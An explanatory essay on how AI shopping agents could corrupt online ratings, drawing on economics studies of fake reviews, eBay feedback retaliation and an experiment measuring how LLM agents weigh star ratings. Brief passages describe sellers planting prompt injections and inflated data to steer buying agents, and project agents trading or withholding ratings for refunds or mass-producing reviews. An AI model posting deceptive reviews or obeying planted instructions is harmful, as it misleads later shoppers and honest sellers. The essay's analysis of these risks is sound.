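# How AI shopping agents could corrupt online ratings and reviews

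## What do ratings do for a market, and what can shopping agents do to them?

Online marketplaces such as Amazon, eBay and Airbnb ask buyers to rate what they bought, then show later buyers the results as stars, percentages and written reviews. A market's reputation system is the set of rules it uses to collect, combine and display this feedback. AI companies now offer shopping agents, which are AI systems that search, buy, message sellers or post feedback for a consumer, called the agent's principal. Reputation systems developed around human customers, who find complaining tiresome and have time to write only so many reviews. Agents remove those limits, which could make ratings less reliable.

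### The problem that ratings solve

A seller usually knows more about the goods than the buyer does, which economists call information asymmetry. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, used second-hand cars to show how this can shut a market down ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Suppose that the cars in a town are worth between nothing and $2,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and that each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold. But buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so all the cars sell at a single price. If that price is $1,000, owners whose cars are worth more than that to them keep them. The remaining cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so buyers will not pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, more owners withdraw, and the average car on offer is now worth only about $560 to a buyer. The same happens at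 every lower price, so nothing sells. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining Akerlof's share of that year's economics prize, called the article "probably the single most important contribution" to the economics of information.

Selling online makes the asymmetry worse because buyers cannot handle the goods first, as they can in a shop. Tadelis points out in *Reputation, Feedback, and Trust in Online Platforms* that online buyers often cannot check who the seller is either, so many people did not expect online marketplaces to take off. Early marketplaces used feedback from past buyers as a substitute for inspection. Fradkin writes in *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* that these systems warn buyers away from bad sellers and give sellers a reason to behave well. On eBay these two effects reinforced each other, as buyers who trusted the site attracted sellers who wanted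 the larger market.

Ratings can make cheating unprofitable, even for a seller with no scruples and no fear of the courts. Suppose a seller gains G by shipping a shoddy item, a cheated buyer reports it publicly with probability q, and each report reduces the seller's later profit by L. Honesty is more profitable when q × L is greater than G. If a seller could save $10 by passing off a used part as new but would lose $200 in later profit from a bad review, the seller does better by staying honest as long as more than one in twenty cheated buyers posts a review. But q depends on buyers taking the trouble to write reviews, and L depends on later buyers believing them.

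### Why honest reviews are scarce

A buyer can write a useful review only after she has bought the product. Writing it takes her ten minutes, and she learns nothing new from it. All of the benefit goes to strangers, and any number of them can read the review without using it up or paying for it, which makes it what economists call a public good. If it saves a thousand later shoppers ten cents each, it is worth $100 to them and nothing to her, so most people in her position won't write one.

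Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser (1999) noted in *The Market for Evaluations* that computer networks had cut the cost of distributing an opinion almost to zero, but that opinions themselves would still be in short supply. Somebody also has to try a product first, and the people who do may not be the best ones to do it. The right number of reviews also depends on what the first ones contain. Two reports of a kettle catching fire may be enough to judge it, while two lukewarm reports of a novel are not. As a remedy, they proposed a computerised market that would pay people for evaluations.

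Ratings suffer from selection bias because the people who write reviews are not a fair sample of buyers. If they were, a small number of reviews would do limited damage. Nosko and Tadelis documented this bias in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets* with data from eBay, where the median seller had 100% positive feedback and the seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. A newcomer who sees a score of 98% will think the seller is excellent, when roughly nine in ten sellers have a better score.

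A made-up example shows how silence can produce such figures. A seller has 1,000 buyers, of whom 900 are satisfied. One in ten satisfied buyers leaves feedback, but only one in fifty dissatisfied buyers does, perhaps because the others fear an argument or have settled the matter privately. The public record then holds 90 good reports and 2 bad ones, which is 98% positive. If the seller gets careless and the number of dissatisfied buyers doubles to 200, the record holds 80 good reports and 4 bad ones, and the score drops by less than three points, to 95%.

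Experienced shoppers can partly correct for this by learning that 95% is a poor score on one site and a decent one on another. That correction works only while the habits behind the scores stay the same, and agents could change who complains, who stays silent and who writes reviews. Nosko and Tadelis argue that buyers judge a whole platform by a single transaction, so a buyer misled by one seller's rating may also abandon the honest sellers there.

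### What shopping agents can do in late 2026

Shopping agents were first used for search and advice, and these remain their most common uses. Amazon, Walmart and Home Depot run their own shopping assistants, and Target's customers can describe an occasion to ChatGPT, get product suggestions and buy them in one checkout, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Such tools read reviews as well as specifications. In The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, the law professors Mark Bartholomew and Samuel Becher count the ability to digest thousands of reviews among the real benefits.

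Several agents also complete the purchase. Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) counts agents' orders on the fraud-prevention firm's own network of merchants and groups the agents by how they pay. ChatGPT and Google's agent mostly use a commerce protocol, a channel through which the store knowingly lets the agent use its checkout. Meta's Muse, xAI's Grok and an agent called Instinct use the store's ordinary web pages, filling the cart and typing in the card details as a person would. Orders placed this second way rose from 15% of agents' orders in the week of September 7 to 80% in the week of November 23. Muse alone placed 53% of agents' orders in the last week of November. Amazon blocks outside agents, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

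Muse matters most here because it can also act after a purchase. Meta launched it on September 8, 2026, for adults in the United States. It can open a browser and fill out forms for users and, in Meta's words, "negotiate on their behalf" (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). Meta told Revell (2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent*) that it can also get a bill lowered, and ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) adds that it can call customer service. Since November 12, paying subscribers have been able to have it telephone businesses and wait on hold (Bell, 2026, *Meta's Muse can now make calls on your behalf*). Together, these are the skills needed to claim a refund. Sellers are getting agents too. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) introduced a version of Muse for small businesses on September 29, so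 agents could soon handle both sides of a dispute.

Muse can already fill out forms, so it needs no further ability to post a review. If the agent works inside the customer's account, the review will carry the verified-purchase label, which shows that the account bought the item. Readers will not be able to tell from the page whether the customer or the agent chose the star rating.

Other products had only been announced or were still prototypes. Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organisation, built an agent that consults its test results and buys a frying pan on request, but its report *Enhancing Trust in Agentic Commerce* describes the agent as a demonstration that the public cannot use. OpenAI announced personal agents called "dots" on September 29 (Bisaha, 2026, *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping*), but no agent of that name appears in Forter's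 counts for late November. In November OpenAI also unveiled a "Wallet" that lets agents pay by card within limits the customer sets.

How widely people use AI for shopping depends on what counts as use. The National Retail Federation, a trade body, found that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend, Bisaha reports. Marketplace's *AI agents that shop for you are changing how retail advertising works* (2026) cites early Adobe data showing that visits to retail sites from AI tools rose more than 150% from the year before. In both cases, a person may still do the buying. Wahba cites survey figures in which 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trusted it to handle a transaction.

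Orders placed by agents made up less than 1% of transactions over Black Friday and Cyber Monday, according to International Business Times' *AI Shopping Agents Took Black Friday by Storm* (2026). Landymore's *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that the payment company Stripe recorded $20 million of these orders over those days. Stripe handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same period in 2025, so the agents' share would be about 0.05%.

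Forter saw 197 times as many orders from agents as in the 2025 peak season. The security firm Cheq told Angelo (2026), in *Ecommerce confronts AI shopping agents ahead of holiday season*, that traffic from agents rose a hundredfold in the 45 days after Muse and Instinct came out. Both firms sell services for dealing with agents, and both increases started from a very small base, but they show that agents' activity can grow quickly.

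The agents also make many mistakes. Wahba reports that Visa had 22 of them shop for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each, and that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or even a suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question, such as whether the television had to work with a games console. These mistakes can also distort ratings, because an unhappy customer may blame the product for the agent's error.

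### Four routes to harm

An agent could trade a rating, which means giving, changing, withholding or withdrawing it in return for a concession such as a refund or a free item. The complaining buyer gains and the seller pays less than L, but the next buyer never learns what happened. Human buyers and sellers already make such deals, but the claim that shopping agents will do so routinely is a projection.

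Software can also produce reviews in bulk, because a language model can write a plausible one for almost no money and a single party can post them from many accounts. People are already documented using AI to write fake reviews, but it is a projection that ordinary customers' agents would join in, with a real purchase behind each review.

Shopping agents could also reduce the number of reviews people write. An agent that picks the shoes and deals with the shop never wears them, and the person who does may never see the request for a review, so q falls. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes what an agent can verify, such as a battery's voltage, from what it can't, such as whether a novel will move its reader. Meta, at least, has little reason to seek the missing reviews, since its agent Muse is free to use and Meta hopes to cover its costs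 from fees on purchases, according to Landymore. The shortage and bias of human reviews are documented, while the further loss from delegation is a projection, though a fairly safe one if people come to delegate whole purchases.

False reviews could also mislead the agents that do the buying. Abdollahpouri and colleagues at Spotify warn that sellers may feed agents inflated product data, synthetic content or prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a page for a language model to obey. They present this as an extension of shilling, the documented practice of gaming a recommendation system with fake ratings, but its spread to shopping agents is their forecast.

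Agents place only a tiny share of orders, which limits some of these routes more than others. Reviews go missing only to the extent that people hand whole purchases to agents, so that loss must still be small. An agent can trade a rating without having placed the order, since a customer can buy a kettle themselves and leave the complaint to Muse. False reviews can also mislead an assistant that only recommends products, and far more people take an AI system's advice on what to buy than let one pay.

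## How far do ratings steer purchases, and what do false ones cost?

A false rating earns a seller nothing unless ratings change what people buy. Sales figures alone can't show whether they do, because a good restaurant will have high ratings and full tables even if none of its diners has read a review.

### Stars and sales

Luca (2011), in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue*, separated the effect of ratings from the effect of quality by using the way Yelp rounded each restaurant's average rating to the nearest half star. A restaurant with an average of 3.24 showed three stars and one with 3.26 showed three and a half, although diners liked them almost equally well. Nothing else about restaurants should change abruptly at 3.25, so if revenue jumps there, the displayed stars must have caused the jump. Luca applied this method, called a regression discontinuity design, to revenue data from Washington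 State and found that an extra star raised a restaurant's revenue by 5% to 9%.

The effect appeared at independent restaurants but not at chains, presumably because diners already knew what a chain would serve. Diners responded more strongly to an average rating when it was based on more reviews, or when it came from reviewers whom Yelp had certified as "elite".

Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, used the same design to study restaurant reservations. An extra half star made restaurants sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of 49%, and the effect was larger where diners had fewer other sources of information. Sell-outs can rise a lot while revenue rises a little, because a restaurant with two free tables needs only two more parties to sell out. This could explain why the increase looks much bigger than Luca's figure for revenue.

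Both studies depend on owners not pushing their own ratings over the threshold. If owners whose restaurants average 3.24 post a fake review or two, the restaurants just above the threshold will include those with the keenest or least scrupulous owners. Anderson and Magruder noted that returns of this size give restaurateurs a reason to post fake reviews.

### Who cheats, and what it earns them

A fake review describes an experience the reviewer never had, or misstates one they did have. Fakes are hard to count because they are written to look genuine. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, found a way to estimate their number without judging individual reviews, by comparing the same hotels on two travel sites. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked a night there through the site in the previous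 six months, which made faking much more expensive.

The two sites may attract different travellers, so a hotel's scores could differ between them without any cheating. Mayzlin and colleagues therefore asked whether the gap was wider for hotels whose owners had more to gain from cheating. They expected it to be wider for independent hotels with small owners, which had less to lose than chains because a scandal at one chain hotel would also hurt the chain's others. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner. That is a substantial number, since the average hotel had 37 five-star reviews.

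A hotel next door to an independent hotel with a small owner also had about six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 30 reviews of one or two stars. These estimates would be too high if TripAdvisor's users liked independent hotels more, and their neighbours less, than Expedia's users did.

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) estimated fraud by counting the reviews that Yelp's software had filtered out as suspicious, about 16% of all restaurant reviews. A filter will catch some honest reviews and miss some fakes, so the true rate could be higher or lower. According to Boston University's summary, restaurants trying to offset bad reviews cheated most, and chains cheated least. Some restaurants also posted false complaints about competitors.

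In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2021) observed the cheating directly. Between October 2019 and June 2020, their research assistants identified about 1,500 Amazon products whose sellers were soliciting paid five-star reviews in private Facebook groups. The products averaged 4.4 stars when the researchers first saw them, compared with 4.2 for the products beside them in search results, though earlier paid reviews may have inflated the 4.4. Almost none came from a well-known brand.

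Once a campaign began, the weekly average of new ratings rose from 4.3 stars to a peak of 4.5, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. Sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. The higher ratings lasted two to four weeks. After sellers stopped recruiting, their sales fell and their new ratings dropped below their starting level, so sellers had to keep buying reviews to keep the gains.

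Sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising during their campaigns, and either could have raised sales. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He and colleagues used a mass deletion of reviews that Amazon carried out in March 2020. The sellers of 74 products happened to start recruiting reviewers around that time and gained almost no reviews from it. Relative to those products, the sales rank of other sellers' products fell by about 31%, which is an improvement because the best seller is ranked 1. He and colleagues report 45.5%, but their coefficient, a fall of 0.375 in the logarithm of the rank, works out to 31%. When they repeated the comparison with invented deletion dates four weeks earlier or later, the difference disappeared, as it should if the reviews were responsible.

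He and colleagues also worked out how many extra sales a bought review must generate to pay for itself. The review costs the seller the item, plus tax, payment fees and Amazon's commission. If m is the seller's margin as a share of the price, and the commission is 8%, the break-even number of extra sales is

(1.175 − m) / (m − 0.08).

Suppose two products both sell for $25, but the worse one costs $15 to make and the better one costs $20, so their margins are 40% and 20%. To break even on each bought review, the seller of the worse product needs 2.4 extra sales, while the seller of the better one needs 8.1. This calculation leaves out the risk of punishment, but it shows why buying reviews can be most profitable for sellers of bad products.

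Evidence from Amazon suggests that fake reviews lead shoppers to products that disappoint them. The share of one-star reviews rose after fake-review campaigns ended, and it rose most for new products, which had the strongest reason to seek early reviews. Among products that had been on sale for less than 60 days when their campaigns began, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star two months after the campaigns ended. Some of those buyers may have been trying to lower an average they thought inflated, but even they had expected something better than they received. Economic theory had allowed for the opposite result. In a 2006 model by Dellarocas, good sellers bought most of the fake reviews, which then worked much like advertising and helped shoppers find good products.

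### What shoppers lose

*The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment, funded by the consumer organisation Which?, with 10,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant visited an imitation of Amazon and chose among five equally priced headphones, dash-cams or cordless vacuum cleaners. Which? had tested all the products and rated one in each category a "Best Buy" and another a "Don't Buy", but participants did not see those ratings. They had a chance of receiving the product they picked, which gave them a reason to choose well.

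Inflating the star rating of the "Don't Buy" product, the worst option on the page, made people 5.8 percentage points more likely to choose it, an increase of 55%. Adding enthusiastic fake reviews raised its share by about another six points. Together, the inflated rating and fake reviews roughly doubled the number of people who chose it.

Akesson and colleagues estimated the cost of these mistakes by giving another 1,000 people full information about the products and asking what they would pay for each. If false reviews lead a shopper to choose a vacuum cleaner worth $150 to her instead of one worth $200, she has lost $50. The average loss across everyone who saw the inflated stars and fake text was $0.12 for every dollar spent.

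That cost applies when a shopper chooses among five products and the worst one has false reviews. The average cost across a real marketplace should be lower. Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) estimated it for Amazon in *Misinformation and Mistrust*. They combined data on products whose sellers bought reviews with a survey asking shoppers how common they think fake reviews are. They then modeled how shoppers weigh price against the quality they infer from ratings, and used the model to simulate the same market without fake reviews.

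According to UCLA Anderson Review's *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, the sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2% more units as a result, and honest sellers sold 4.4% fewer. A 2024 draft by Gandhi and colleagues puts the average shopper's loss at $0.24 in one place and $0.15 in another, or at most about 1% of a typical purchase. The loss is much smaller than in the British experiment partly because only about one unit in six in the simulation came from a seller who bought reviews, and partly because honest sellers cut their prices to compete, which returned some of the loss to shoppers.

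The draft also estimated how quickly a bought review pays for itself. Most sellers who were already cheating would recover the cost within a few quarters. Only about half of honest sellers would recover it within two years, mainly because they already had more and better genuine ratings. So some honest sellers are passing up a profit, perhaps from conscience or fear of punishment.

In the 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues concluded that fake reviews slightly raise Amazon's revenue, because shoppers who overestimate quality spend more. In the 2025 version, they concluded that fake reviews ultimately harm Amazon, though they still found that it had limited incentives to police them.

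Shoppers are poor at spotting bought reviews. In the survey that UCLA Anderson Review describes, people repeatedly trusted products with bought reviews and suspected honest ones, and reading the reviews did not improve their accuracy. They were wary of five-star ratings, which are a poor sign of cheating, and paid little attention to the number of reviews, one of the best signs that a rating is credible.

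Akesson and colleagues also tested sloppy fakes, in which the reviewer admitted to being paid or described the wrong product, and these had similar effects to the polished ones. Fake reviews harmed people who shopped online often more than those who didn't, so practice doesn't seem to help. A warning at the top of the page, with tips on spotting fakes, reduced the loss by 44%.

### How AI buyers weigh ratings

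In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop called ACES to test what AI agents respond to. They told each agent to choose something good for a typical person. The agent saw a page of eight products in two rows of four and put one in the cart. The products came from real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. For each category, they generated 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly altering prices, star ratings, review counts and badges. Because the ratings varied at random, any extra purchases of higher-rated products must have come from the ratings themselves.

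Allouah and colleagues then gave each product a score that adds up the effects of its rating, price, review count, position and badges. In their model, the chance that an agent buys a product is proportional to e raised to the power of its score. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, one star adds 4.9 to the score, so a tenth of a star adds 0.49 and multiplies the product's odds by e^0.49, or about 1.63. A product with a 10% chance of being bought has odds of 1 to 9, and the extra tenth of a star raises them to 1.63 to 9, a 15.4% chance.

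The table gives Allouah and colleagues' results for three models. The second and fifth columns are for a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time. The third and fourth show how much the seller could raise the price without losing sales.

| Model | Chance of selection with 0.1 star more | Price rise offset by 0.1 star | Price rise offset by twice the reviews | Chance of selection with an "Overall Pick" badge |
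|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4% | about a third | 19% | 24.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.3% | 67% | 37% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.0% | about a quarter | 17% | 42.6% |

For GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star had as much effect as the shop's own endorsement. That tenth of a star raised an agent's purchases by 54% to 103%, while a whole extra star in the British experiment raised demand for the worst product by only 38%.

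The two experiments are not equivalent, because the human shoppers could open product pages and look things up elsewhere, while the agents had to choose from a single page of search results. Allouah and colleagues did not test people on the same pages. An agent that could read more would probably rely less on star ratings, but the gap is probably too wide for the set-up to explain all of it.

ACES contained no fake reviews, but its randomisation also makes it informative about false ratings. The extra tenths of a star were unrelated to quality, and the agents followed them anyway. A tenth of a star that a seller had bought would have looked the same to them. The table therefore gives a rough idea of how much a false rating could influence an agent that takes ratings at face value.

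ACES did not test whether agents would take suspicious reviews at face value, because its pages showed average ratings and review counts but no review text. Human shoppers are poor at discounting such reviews, and agents might do better because they can read every review. The agents in ACES also gave weight to the number of reviews, which human shoppers mostly neglected. This protects only partly against manipulation, since the Amazon campaigns nearly doubled the rate of new reviews as well as raising the average rating.

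Instructions only partly changed the agents' priorities. They became more sensitive to price and less influenced by badges when asked to put price first, but they still favoured products at the top of the page when asked to ignore position. Newer models have since replaced all three models, so the exact sizes of these effects will have changed. Google's update of Gemini 2.5 Flash from a preview to the official release was enough to shift sales between products and move the model's preference from the bottom row to the top. The preference for higher ratings is more likely to have lasted, since a sensible shopper would share it.

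### When many buyers share one model

Some human shoppers read only the one-star reviews and others buy the brand they grew up with, so a false rating sways only some of them. Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, argues that delegating purchases to AI agents removes this variety. A model tends to respond to the same page in the same way for millions of customers, which turns them into "a single predictable target". A seller can find out what works by trial and error, without understanding why, and then use it on everyone who relies on that model.

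ACES partly supports this argument. The models' choices differed, with Claude Sonnet 4 choosing one Fitbit watch 45% of the time and the other two choosing it about 25% of the time. But in some categories, purchases were so concentrated that certain brands never sold. Allouah and colleagues also had an AI system revise one product's description for each model and category. Three-quarters of the revisions made no significant difference, but the rest raised the product's share of purchases by 9 to 24 percentage points. A seller who finds an effective revision gets that increase across all customers who use the model.

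The incentive to buy ratings is strongest where rival products are nearly the same. In another ACES test, the listings were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1 failed to pick it 15.1% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 failed 28.7% of the time. If eight sellers offer the same kettle to 10,000 customers, with equal ratings and random choices, each seller gets 1,250 orders. If one seller gains a tenth of a star, these error rates imply that it would get about 8,500 orders if the customers all shop through GPT-4.1, or about 7,100 if they use Claude Sonnet 4. By He and colleagues' arithmetic, a bought review pays for itself if it brings in only a handful of those orders.

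Allouah and colleagues count it as an error when a model fails to pick the higher-rated listing. They found that newer models made fewer of these errors, and Gemini 2.0 Flash already had a failure rate of zero. This is an improvement when ratings are honest, but when some are false, a model that never makes this error sends every order to the seller with the highest displayed rating, regardless of how the seller got it. The other seven kettle sellers would then have to buy ratings too or lose nearly all their sales. If they all did, the ratings would rise together and no seller would be ahead.

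A bought rating could also sway agents indirectly, by moving the product up the search results. In a study by He and colleagues, products rose in Amazon's search results during review-buying campaigns and kept their better positions for at least two months afterwards. All three models in ACES favoured the top row. Claude Sonnet 4 was five times as likely to choose a product in the middle of the top row as the same product in the bottom right corner.

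Affonso's simulation contained six sellers, a platform and one AI buyer, whose biases he set in advance from published measurements. When the sellers learned to exploit those biases while the platform ranked products by quality, shoppers ended up 9.6% better off, because the best sellers had the largest margins and could spend the most on persuasion. Shoppers ended up 37.1% worse off when the platform also learned to exploit the buyer, by giving more weight to sellers' payments in its rankings.

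That reassurance doesn't carry over well to ratings, which the simulation left out. A real platform cannot observe quality directly and infers it partly from ratings, so bought reviews can distort the ranking that is supposed to protect shoppers. The assumption about margins is also doubtful. In He and colleagues' example, the shoddy product had the larger margin, which made each fake review a better investment for its seller.

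Agents still place so few orders that sellers who buy ratings are mostly trying to fool people. The incentive to fool agents will grow if more people delegate their purchases and agents keep relying on displayed average ratings. It would shrink if agents used evidence that sellers can't buy, such as the product tests that Consumer Reports' prototype uses.

Buyers also benefit from sharing a model. A seller who has learned what works on one version may lose that advantage with the next update, which makes a long campaign riskier. And if a developer trained its model to disregard suspicious ratings, false ones would stop influencing purchases for all of that model's users at once. Human shoppers have to learn to disregard them one by one, and the warning that Akesson and colleagues gave shoppers removed less than half of the harm.

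## What happens to ratings that are exchanged for refunds, discounts or favours?

An honest buyer can also make a product's ratings misleading by accepting a refund, discount or favour in return for her silence. Suppose a kettle leaks, its owner posts a one-star review, and the seller pays her $20 to delete it. Nobody has written anything false, but later shoppers won't see her warning about the leak.

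Such deals can make cheating profitable. Take the seller who gains $10 by passing off a used part as new and loses $200 in later profit (L) from each public complaint. If one cheated buyer in ten complains and there are no deals, each used part costs the seller an average of $20 in later profit, so honesty pays better. If four in five complainers accept $20 to stay quiet, the average complaint costs the seller $56 instead of $200. Each used part then costs an average of $5.60, which is less than the $10 gained by cheating.

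Cheating would become unprofitable again if more than about 18% of cheated buyers complained, which might happen once buyers learned that complaining earns $20. So the payments can deter sellers from cheating if enough buyers demand them. Even then, newcomers would see only a fifth of the complaints.

### Retaliation on eBay

Until May 2008, buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other as positive, neutral or negative, and each rating appeared as soon as it was submitted, so whoever rated second could match the rating they had received. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2012) found in *Engineering Trust* that about 65% of the traders in one of their eBay datasets had both bought and sold, and eBay combined the ratings from both roles into one score. A buyer who also sold therefore risked her own reputation as a seller when she criticised another seller.

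Bolton and colleagues looked for signs of retaliation in about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. The buyer's and seller's ratings agreed much more closely when the seller rated second (a correlation of 0.88) than when the buyer did (0.35). The order should not have mattered if traders were only reporting how a sale had gone. Sellers also gave negative ratings faster when they had just received one, after a median of 0.8 days instead of three.

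In 2007 eBay began letting buyers rate sellers anonymously alongside their public rating, with one to five stars each for the item's description, the seller's communication, the shipping speed and the shipping charges. Sellers saw only the averages, so they could not tell who had marked them down. About 15% of the buyers who gave the lowest anonymous score, and 30% of those who gave the next lowest, rated the same seller positively in public.

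These buyers had judged the risk correctly. Sellers retaliated 46.8% of the time when a buyer gave the lowest anonymous score and a negative public rating, but only 0.4% of the time when the buyer gave that score and a positive public rating. Retaliation was still rare overall, appearing in fewer than 1.2% of the transactions that both sides rated, because sellers seldom need to retaliate when the threat alone deters negative ratings.

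Other unhappy buyers said nothing. In *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, Dellarocas and Wood (2006) tried to estimate what silent buyers thought, using 51,062 rare-coin auctions from 2002. Buyers left feedback on about two-thirds of these, and 99% of it was positive. They based the estimate on who commented first, what they wrote, how long they took and how the other side responded. Roughly speaking, satisfied buyers usually returned a seller's praise, so a buyer who stayed silent after receiving praise was more likely to be unhappy.

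Dellarocas and Wood concluded that 78.9% of buyers were satisfied, 20.4% were mildly dissatisfied and 0.7% were very dissatisfied. When the seller had not yet commented, mildly dissatisfied buyers had only a 2.6% chance of leaving feedback, compared with 67.7% for satisfied buyers and 78.6% for very dissatisfied ones. The last figure is imprecise because so few buyers were very dissatisfied.

At those rates, 1,000 buyers would produce about 534 reports from satisfied buyers, five from mildly dissatisfied buyers and five or six from very dissatisfied buyers. The reports would be 98% positive although more than a fifth of the buyers were unhappy. This may understate the problem, because the method assumes that traders sometimes stay silent but never lie, and the anonymous ratings later showed that some unhappy buyers did post praise.

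Traders also exchanged favours without discussing them. Praise from a seller more than tripled the rate at which satisfied buyers posted praise, and cut the rate at which mildly dissatisfied buyers complained by nearly two-thirds. Sellers who received a positive rating also became about three-quarters less likely to report a buyer who had seriously let them down, for example by never paying. But very dissatisfied buyers became more likely to complain after the seller praised them. Sellers could rate each sale only once, so they could no longer retaliate after giving praise.

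Field data like these can't show how much the distortion harmed the market, so Bolton and colleagues also ran a laboratory market with 192 students. In each round, buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose how much of the promised quality to deliver to the winner. Under eBay's rules, a seller with ten more positive than negative ratings had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality. That rose to about 80% when buyers could add an anonymous rating, and also when both ratings instead stayed hidden until both traders had had a chance to rate, much as they do on Airbnb now.

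Students trading under eBay's rules realised 47% of the value that perfect trading would have produced. The anonymous rating increased the value they realised by 27%. Hiding the ratings increased it by 16%, which could have been chance. With the ratings hidden, traders could no longer give praise in the hope of getting some back, and the share of buyers who left feedback fell from 80% to 68%.

### Agreeing to withdraw complaints

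Between 2004 and 2008, eBay let two traders withdraw their ratings of each other if both agreed. The rule was meant to encourage sellers to put things right, but it also gave sellers who had received a negative rating a reason to give one back, even to a blameless buyer, because they could then offer to withdraw it if the buyer did the same. *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets* (Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels, 2015) quotes a 2007 advice column in which Frank Fortunato told sellers to leave the buyer a negative rating before telephoning, because it "gives you leverage in further negotiations".

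Many sellers seem to have thought the same way. In 573,567 eBay transactions from June 2007, sellers who had answered a negative rating with one of their own asked for a withdrawal 39% of the time, compared with 16% for sellers who had left no rating. Within about four months, 16.3% of buyers' negative ratings had been removed and a further 9.5% were under negotiation. Only about 45% of all the ratings removed were withdrawn by agreement. Most of the rest were removed for other reasons, such as a buyer's failure to pay.

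Fortunato's tactic does not seem to have worked. Sellers who retaliated and then asked for a withdrawal succeeded less often than sellers who asked without retaliating. The retaliators may have been worse at dealing with people, but Bolton and colleagues favour another explanation. They suggest that a buyer who has already been treated badly resents an undeserved negative rating so much that she refuses to withdraw hers, even though refusing leaves the undeserved one on her own record. If so, buyers' anger helped keep negative ratings in place for later buyers to see, and that protection could be lost if shopping agents don't get angry.

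Students gave in more readily. *Fixing feedback revision rules in online markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues, 2023) analysed a laboratory market in which 320 students played 60 rounds as buyers or sellers. The buyer decided whether to pay 100 units, and the seller chose a quality from 0% to 100%. Each percentage point cost the seller one unit and was worth three to the buyer. The traders then rated each other and had a chance to make amends by paying late or improving the quality.

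Of the sellers who delivered nothing, 8% ended up with a positive rating when ratings were final, compared with 49% when the two traders could agree to turn their negative ratings into positive ones. Ratings became a less reliable guide to whom to trust, and traders cooperated less. Buyers became 20 percentage points less likely to pay at the outset, and the quality that sellers first delivered fell by 11 points.

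A small change to the rule fixed this by letting each trader decide alone whether to revise the rating they had given, once both had agreed to reopen their ratings. Softening a rating no longer guaranteed anything in return, and undeserved positive ratings fell back to about the level seen when ratings were final. Buyers paid more often than they did under final ratings, perhaps because a second chance helped both sides work out what the other expected. Sellers in the experiment could improve the goods to get a better rating but could not offer money for one, so the results do not show how well the rule would work if a seller offered a buyer $20 to change a rating.

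### What changed when sellers lost their weapon

eBay announced in January 2008 that sellers were leaving retaliatory feedback eight times as often as buyers. From May, sellers could give buyers a positive rating or none at all. eBay also abolished agreed withdrawals. It later let sellers ask buyers to revise their ratings, but for no more than five in every 1,000 ratings received.

Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016), in *Market Transparency, Adverse Selection, and Moral Hazard*, followed almost 15,000 eBay users to study what happened after the reform. They judged sellers' behaviour by the anonymous ratings, for which buyers had never had to fear retaliation. They could not use the public ratings because the reform had changed what buyers were willing to say there.

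The public ratings got worse at first. When the rule changed, the share of positive feedback dropped by about 0.7 percentage points among users who mainly sold and stayed the same among users who mainly bought. Buyers were evidently reporting problems that they would previously have kept to themselves. Sellers' anonymous scores then rose by 0.058 stars, from an average of 4.706. Scores were so bunched together that this was enough to lift a seller from about the 40th percentile of the old distribution to the 60th. Sellers with below-average records improved almost three times as much as the others.

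Klein and colleagues found no increase in the number of sellers leaving eBay, even among those with poor scores, and concluded that bad sellers had started behaving better. Improving was probably easy for many of them. In an earlier sample of 470 negative comments, 43% of buyers complained about poor communication and 11.5% about slow shipping, although 38% said nothing had arrived.

Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan examined the same reform in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, but attributed between 49% and 77% of the improvement to poor sellers leaving the market or losing sales to better ones. Differences between the samples may explain part of the disagreement. Klein and colleagues deliberately included many large sellers and had no anonymous scores for anyone with fewer than ten ratings in a year, so they could easily have missed small sellers who gave up. In either case,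 buyers got better service once they could complain safely.

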